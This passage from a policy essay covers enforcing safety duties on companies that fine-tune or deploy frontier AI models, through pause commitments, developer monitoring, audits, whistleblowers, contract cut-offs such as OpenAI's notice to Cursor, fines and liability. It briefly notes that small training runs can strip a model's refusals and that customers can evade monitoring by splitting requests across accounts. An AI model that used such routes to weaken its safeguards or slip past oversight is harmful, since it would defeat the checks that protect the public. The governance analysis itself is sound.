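4. The company states which activities it will stop for each danger. For cyberattacks it might begin with tools, and for biological weapons with the answers themselves. It also says whether staff may continue to use the model.
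5. Each high-risk product has a fallback that has passed an evaluation for the same danger. Where there is no such fallback, the work stops.
6. The company tells the developer, its hosts, its customers and any authority with a right to know. Its contracts require hosts and resellers to pass the notice on, and require customers with their own copies to switch them off and confirm that they have done so.
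7. Work resumes only after the company has fixed the cause and repeated the relevant tests. If the developer returns a changed model, the company tests that version before reconnecting its agents.
8. The company can't weaken the promise during a pause. At other times it publishes the change and its reasons at least 90 days before the new terms apply. If it wants an exception for what competitors do, it must define that exception beforehand and have someone outside the company confirm that the conditions are met.

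The 90-day period is a judgement, not a figure taken from an existing policy. A full evaluation can take weeks, so a shorter period would let a company change its commitment after a worrying early result but before the evaluation ends.

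## Enforcing the duties across companies and borders

A company can publish a commitment like this and then ignore it. Somebody has to find out that the company holds a frontier model and has changed it, check what it says about its tests, make it stop if it refuses to, and settle who pays if people are harmed. The upstream developer can do part of this through its contracts. Cloud hosts, auditors, employees, courts and governments can do other parts, and what each can do depends on how the company holds the model.

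| Method | Kinds of hold on which it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | All but downloaded open weights | Customers change after they sign up |
| Monitoring by the developer | Interface use and fine-tuning on the developer's servers; licensed copies and partnerships only if the contract gives the developer the logs | Costs customers some privacy |
| Licence terms | All five, though many open licences set few limits | Somebody has to notice a breach and act on it |
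| Cloud hosts and model hubs | Any model on their machines, including open weights | No effect on a company's own computers |
| Regulators' demands and tests | All five, within the regulator's territory | The regulator has to know whom to ask |
| Audits | All five, if a law or contract requires them | The auditor sees mostly what the company shows |
| Whistleblowers | All five, if the company has staff who understand the risk | Speaking up can cost them their careers |
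| Liability | All five | Comes after the harm, and the victim has to prove the cause |

No one can recall weights that people have already downloaded. A model hub can delete the page that offered them, and a court can order a company to destroy its copy, but the other copies still work.

### Finding the companies and what they have changed

A developer can learn most about a customer when the customer signs up. It can ask who owns the company, what it wants to build and who will use the result, much as a bank does before opening an account. But the answers go out of date. OpenAI's contract with Cursor covered one such change by giving OpenAI a limited time to cancel if Cursor came under new control. A developer would hear about a $60 billion takeover from the news, but it would probably not hear that a small company had hired three virologists. Contracts could require customers to report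 changes of that kind, along with any training run above an agreed size.

Monitoring can catch some of what customers leave out. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes unusually strong terms with the US defence department. The models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field, and OpenAI does not supply versions without safety training. OpenAI operates the safety filters, and its staff with security clearance stay involved. This is OpenAI's own account of the contract, but if it is accurate, even a very powerful customer can buy access without getting a copy of the models.

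A customer can still spread its requests over many accounts, and a reseller's account may mix requests from companies unknown to the developer. OpenAI says that Elon Musk admitted under oath in a court case this year that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The admission does not show whether OpenAI's own systems had already detected the violation.

Closer monitoring reduces customers' privacy. The Indian Express's *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) reports that programmers liked Cursor partly for its zero-data-retention arrangements, under which their code isn't stored after the model has answered. But without stored records, it is hard to catch someone who assembles an attack from harmless-looking requests over several weeks. A developer could have software check every request and store only the suspicious ones, for a limited time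 and out of reach of staff who build competing products. This approach would still miss some of these slow attacks.

If a developer monitors too little, victims or outside researchers will tend to be the first to report misuse. Signs of too much monitoring would include a leak of stored conversations or a steady loss of law-abiding customers to unmonitored open-weight models.

Cloud hosts can also see the size of a computing job. Company B's training run would occupy ten thousand chips for six weeks, which no host could overlook. Company A's two weeks on a thousand chips would look like many other customers' work, and a small run to remove a model's refusals would not stand out. Hosts see nothing if a company runs the job on its own chips. Model hubs could require uploaders to name the base model, although an uploader can lie.

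Governments can require companies to declare themselves. In the EU, a company whose model meets the systemic-risk condition has two weeks to notify the Commission. The Commission has also sent information requests to more than 30 companies. These requests help it check companies it already knows about, but they can't uncover a company that nobody has thought to ask. Missing declarations will most likely come to light when an outsider traces a product to a base model its maker never declared, as happened with Composer 2, or when an incident report mentions a model that isn't in any register.

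### Checking what companies say about their tests

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) describes how California's act divides this work between companies and public bodies. Frontier companies hold most of the expertise, so they design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies get powers to check it. The paper argues that this division helps with the dilemma between acting early, which may lock in bad policy, and waiting, which may leave people exposed. It also says California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

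Requesting a company's documents will reveal a missing evaluation but is less likely to reveal a bad one, because a report can be well written even if the test had too few tasks or a poor scaffold. An audit checks whether the company followed its stated procedure, so a company with a weak procedure can still pass. Showing that a score was wrong requires someone with the same access to the model to repeat the test.

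The EU has all these kinds of powers. The Commission can ask a provider for documents and, if they are inadequate, can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Illinois's yearly audits start in 2028. Two warning signs to watch for are auditors who never report a failure and companies that change auditors after an unfavourable report.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but has no legal power to make companies cooperate. In March 2025 Williams and colleagues wrote that people expected an upcoming UK bill to place obligations on developers of the most powerful models. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the country still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and that the institute depended on voluntary cooperation. Such cooperation doesn't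 guarantee that the institute will see new models before release or hear about incidents, or that anybody will act when its assessment differs from the company's.

The committee also heard that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. If that is a problem among a few large labs, it would be a bigger one among dozens of modifiers that have never run dangerous-capability evaluations.

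Public testers are also short of money. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the US government's testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. A regulator with that budget could repeat only a sample of companies' tests, and should focus on the fields where an error would do the most damage.

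A second parliamentary committee, on human rights, wants a statutory AI body that could test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, doubt that one body could know enough about every sector, and point out that AI products keep changing after release. The first objection is weaker for dangerous-capability tests, because they check for the same few dangers in every industry. The second is stronger, and is a reason to approve a training procedure in advance, as in medicine.

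### Trade secrets

Developers and modifiers both have legitimate reasons to withhold test results from each other, but a regulator can still receive them. Under SB 53, a company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents it publishes, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A similar rule would let modifiers withhold their data and methods from competitors while keeping them available to the regulator.

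Some companies would redact too much. Outsiders could suspect this if a company published a conclusion about risk without any scores, or if two companies using the same base model published conclusions that couldn't both be right. The regulator could confirm it by reading the unredacted reports.

### Employees who speak up

Employees can reveal things that a regulator would not find by requesting documents, such as a test that managers stopped early. Every kind of company has employees, including those that run open-weight models on their own machines. On 13 October 2026, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Parliament why they had left over safety concerns. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), members put their evidence straight to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic,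 Meta and Google DeepMind.

The Society for Computers & Law reports that former employees described how commercial pressure, contractual restrictions and financial disincentives discourage people from raising concerns. Staff at a company that only modifies a model may be in a worse position. If only four people worked on an evaluation, their employer can easily guess which of them reported it. SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers, so on the narrow reading it gives these staff no special protection, although general employment law may help them.

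An absence of reports proves little. If people regularly speak up only after they have left or their shares have vested, the protections for current staff aren't working.

### The OpenAI and Microsoft safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft tried a form of shared control by setting up a joint deployment safety board to review powerful models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of its search engine, Bing, in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed the test used GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Kokotajlo had heard this from others, and said the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the test.

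Microsoft's spokesman at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model, and said that the board's predecessor had approved the first GPT-4 product in early 2023. After the article appeared, Microsoft corrected itself, saying that some small tests had included results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand but had approved them later. The best-known accounts from OpenAI's side come from people who have left the company, not from a company statement.

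Microsoft's correction confirms that a model reached the public before the board had reviewed it, but doesn't establish that the test did any harm. Microsoft had partnership rights and ran the service, so it could start a test without anyone at OpenAI having to act. A right to approve releases is weak if the partner can release the model without showing anyone the approval.

The warning signs were strange answers that Bing's users reported and, later, the former employee's account. Under a stronger arrangement, the serving software would refuse to run any version that lacked the board's signed approval, and would send both companies a record of each new deployment. A partner with full control of its servers could still remove that check, but only deliberately, and the missing records would reveal the removal.

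### Making a company stop

Developers have the most control over models that customers fine-tune on the developers' own servers. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that fine-tuned versions of those models will stop working on the day OpenAI shuts the models down. Programs that still call them will get an error, because OpenAI won't redirect requests to a newer model. This is an ordinary retirement with six months' notice, but OpenAI could shut down fine-tuned models the same way in an emergency.

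Cloud hosts can act almost as fast on models they serve, as AWS did when it revoked access to Fable 5. If a customer runs a licensed copy on rented machines, the host could also shut down those machines, provided its contract allows it.

Open licences give the developer little to enforce. Apache 2.0, one of the most common, has few conditions, and the developer can't revoke a user's permission to use the model as long as the user meets them. The developer also can't recall copies that have already been downloaded. Under a stricter licence, it could sue companies that broke the terms, but only one at a time.

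A hub can remove a dangerous model and block identical copies by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. But any further training changes the weights, and therefore the fingerprint. If the model reappears under another name and gives nearly the same answers, the removal has failed, and the hub would discover this only by testing new uploads. Removal still makes the model harder to find and stops the hub from supplying it to people who hadn't yet downloaded it.

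### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract with Cursor. This is the best-documented attempt to cut off a large downstream company. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the end date, 76 days later, and said this was the longest notice the contract allowed. Cursor could have chosen an earlier date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026).

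Under the notice, models already in Cursor would keep working until the end date, but OpenAI would supply no new ones under the contract. OpenAI could therefore keep its upcoming model, Astra, out of Cursor's service immediately, but could withdraw the existing models only when the notice period ended. That delay protects customers in a commercial dispute, but it would be too long if Cursor's agent had just proved able to break into banks, unless the contract also allowed immediate suspension.

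The cut-off also had gaps. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that programmers could connect their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor for chat and agent requests, though not for automatic completion, background agents or automations. They could also install OpenAI's own coding extension in the editor. Some people would therefore have kept using the same models in Cursor. That makes sense in a dispute about whether SpaceX could be trusted, since OpenAI would deal with each user directly, but it might have done very little about a dangerous combination of model and tools.

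The loss would not have hurt Cursor much either. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who now works at SpaceX, said that OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of user traffic. In the statement quoted by The Indian Express, he said Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business". The notice did not affect Composer 2, because Cursor had built its weights from Moonshot's model and OpenAI had no rights over them.

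On 12 November, OpenAI announced a temporary extension for Cursor instead of cutting it off, with no stated end date, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November. Two days later, OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models there. Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026) reports that the agreement also adds the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, which OpenAI had given as a reason for extra caution in August and which IDC had expected Cursor to lose.

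OpenAI's threat may have won it better terms without interrupting anyone's work. OpenAI says that the agreement strengthens protections around how customers use its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both teams made the deal possible. But Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) notes that neither company disclosed the financial terms, and the public description of the protections is too vague for outsiders to assess.

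The motives may also have been commercial. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays unconfirmed guesses by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted revenue from a popular tool before it sells shares to the public, and that SpaceX hopes to rent computing power to OpenAI. The case is fair evidence that a supplier can use a contract to extract concessions, but it does little to show that contracts will protect the public, because the supplier can drop its objection in private without explaining why.

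To make it harder for developers to use safety as a pretext for cutting off rivals, a regulator could require them to record every cut-off made on safety grounds, with the reason and the conditions for restoring access. The record would show whether a developer mostly cut off its rivals while letting other customers with similar breaches keep their accounts.

### Fines and orders

The European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that modifies a model is subject to the same powers once it counts as a provider, though a recall of open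 weights can only stop further supply.

California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the act's $500 million threshold for "large". The penalty applies if a company breaks its own published framework, so a lab that includes a pause commitment in its framework takes on some legal risk if it ignores that commitment. But the lab can also change the framework if it publishes the change and the reason within 30 days.

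The maximum penalty depends on how a court would count violations. Suppose a covered company released three versions a day for 30 days without the assessment its framework required. The maximum would be $90 million if each release counted as a violation, but only $1 million if the whole month counted as one, and a company in a hurry might accept a $1 million fine to release sooner. Repeated small fines with no change in conduct would be the clearest sign that the penalty is too low.

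The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to press reports. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. None of the companies that signed is known mainly for modifying other developers' models. SpaceX owns both xAI and Cursor, so xAI's signature might cover Grok Build, but only if SpaceX chooses to read it that way. Breaches of the accord could go unnoticed unless the auditors publish their findings.

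### The Commons committee's power to stop

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. It wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, the regulator could order outside checks of a company's safety claims, halt high-risk training runs or tests, postpone or ban a release, and shut down a service whose risks nobody can control.

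These powers cover more of the process than a ban on release would. An order to pause training could stop a modifier before it had a dangerous model to sell, and a power over testing might have helped with incidents like those at Irregular. Separating the regulator from the institute also makes sense, as long as the institute can pass serious findings to the regulator, because companies may talk more freely to testers who can't fine them.

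The committee treats irreversible release as a separate gap and calls for stronger safeguards for such releases. It heard that companies cannot reliably recall some models once they have been widely copied. An order to suspend a service does not affect copies on private machines, so the regulator would have to use its power before the developer published the weights. In practice, this would require a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, with enough time before release for someone else to check it.

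The summary of *Guardrails for growth* refers to developers, so Parliament would still have to decide whether a company that retrains somebody else's model counts as a developer. If the duty applied only to original developers, Britain would have little to enforce, since few of them are British.

### Paying for the harm

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* criticised how easily developers pass liability to the companies that deploy their systems. Deployers tend to have less power and money than developers, and they often aren't in the best position to spot a risk. The committee wants the duty to prevent harm to fall on whoever can best prevent it.

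Companies usually pass on the cost of liability through an indemnity clause. Suppose a court orders a developer to pay $80 million for harm done by a modified model, and the modifier has promised to reimburse the developer but has only $5 million. The victims can still collect the full sum from the developer, which recovers $5 million and bears the other $75 million. If the law holds only the modifier liable, the victims get $5 million between them. The law therefore matters more to victims than the contract, because an indemnity only moves money between the two companies.

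The committee's principle favours plain deployers, who know little about the model's abilities. It counts against a company like Cursor, whose own training shaped its model's abilities. If a modest fine-tune accidentally weakened the model's refusals, both companies may deserve some blame, the developer because its safeguard was so easy to weaken and the modifier because it didn't check. Courts could divide the damages, but only if they had records of which version each company tested. A law could help by presuming that a modifier caused the harm if it can't produce a valid evaluation of its version.

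Insurance could make small companies' promises to pay more credible. An insurer that had to cover the $80 million would want to see an evaluation first, and might charge less if the results were good. It would probably refuse to cover the largest disasters, because no plausible premium would be enough. An early sign of trouble, well before any disaster, would be start-ups signing contracts with indemnities many times larger than their assets. Later signs would be secret settlements and lawsuits that fail because nobody can establish whose change caused the damage.

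### Companies and models in other countries

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that most of the strongest models come from firms headquartered in the United States or China, outside the reach of British law. It is particularly concerned about Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to adopt and could spread through the British economy without their developers ever dealing with a British authority.

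A practical reason for downstream duties, largely separate from who is better at testing, is that regulators can enforce them on companies in their own country. A British regulator may be unable to make the Chinese developer Moonshot evaluate its model Kimi, but it can require a British company that retrains Kimi to show that its own version is safe. It can also give orders to a data centre in Britain that hosts the model. In a country with few frontier labs, downstream companies may be most of the industry the regulator can reach. Those companies would object that they are paying for tests the foreign developer should have done, and the complaint is fair if their changes were modest. A public institute could test each widely used foreign model once and let every company that builds on it rely on the result.

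A regulator can also make its rules a condition of selling in its territory, as the EU does. This works on a developer that wants European customers, but not on an anonymous group that uploads a modified model, or on a company that serves users from abroad and has no office or assets in the EU. A regulator could identify such companies when they left requests unanswered or moved their hosting shortly before a duty took effect.

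Two governments may also give incompatible orders. Read literally, the US order against foreign nationals using Fable 5 would have kept a European regulator's staff from testing it, even if European law required the developer to give them access. A company facing conflicting orders will probably obey the government that can hurt it more. Governments could avoid some of these conflicts by exempting each other's official testers from export controls and accepting one another's results, so that a model doesn't need a separate confidential test in each country.

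That would require an international agreement, which is some way off. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, while Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to the Associated Press. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want assurance that models passed suitable tests before deployment, and reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. Until governments agree on how to share these assurances and reports, one that wants to stop a foreign model will have to act through the companies in its territory that host or build on it.
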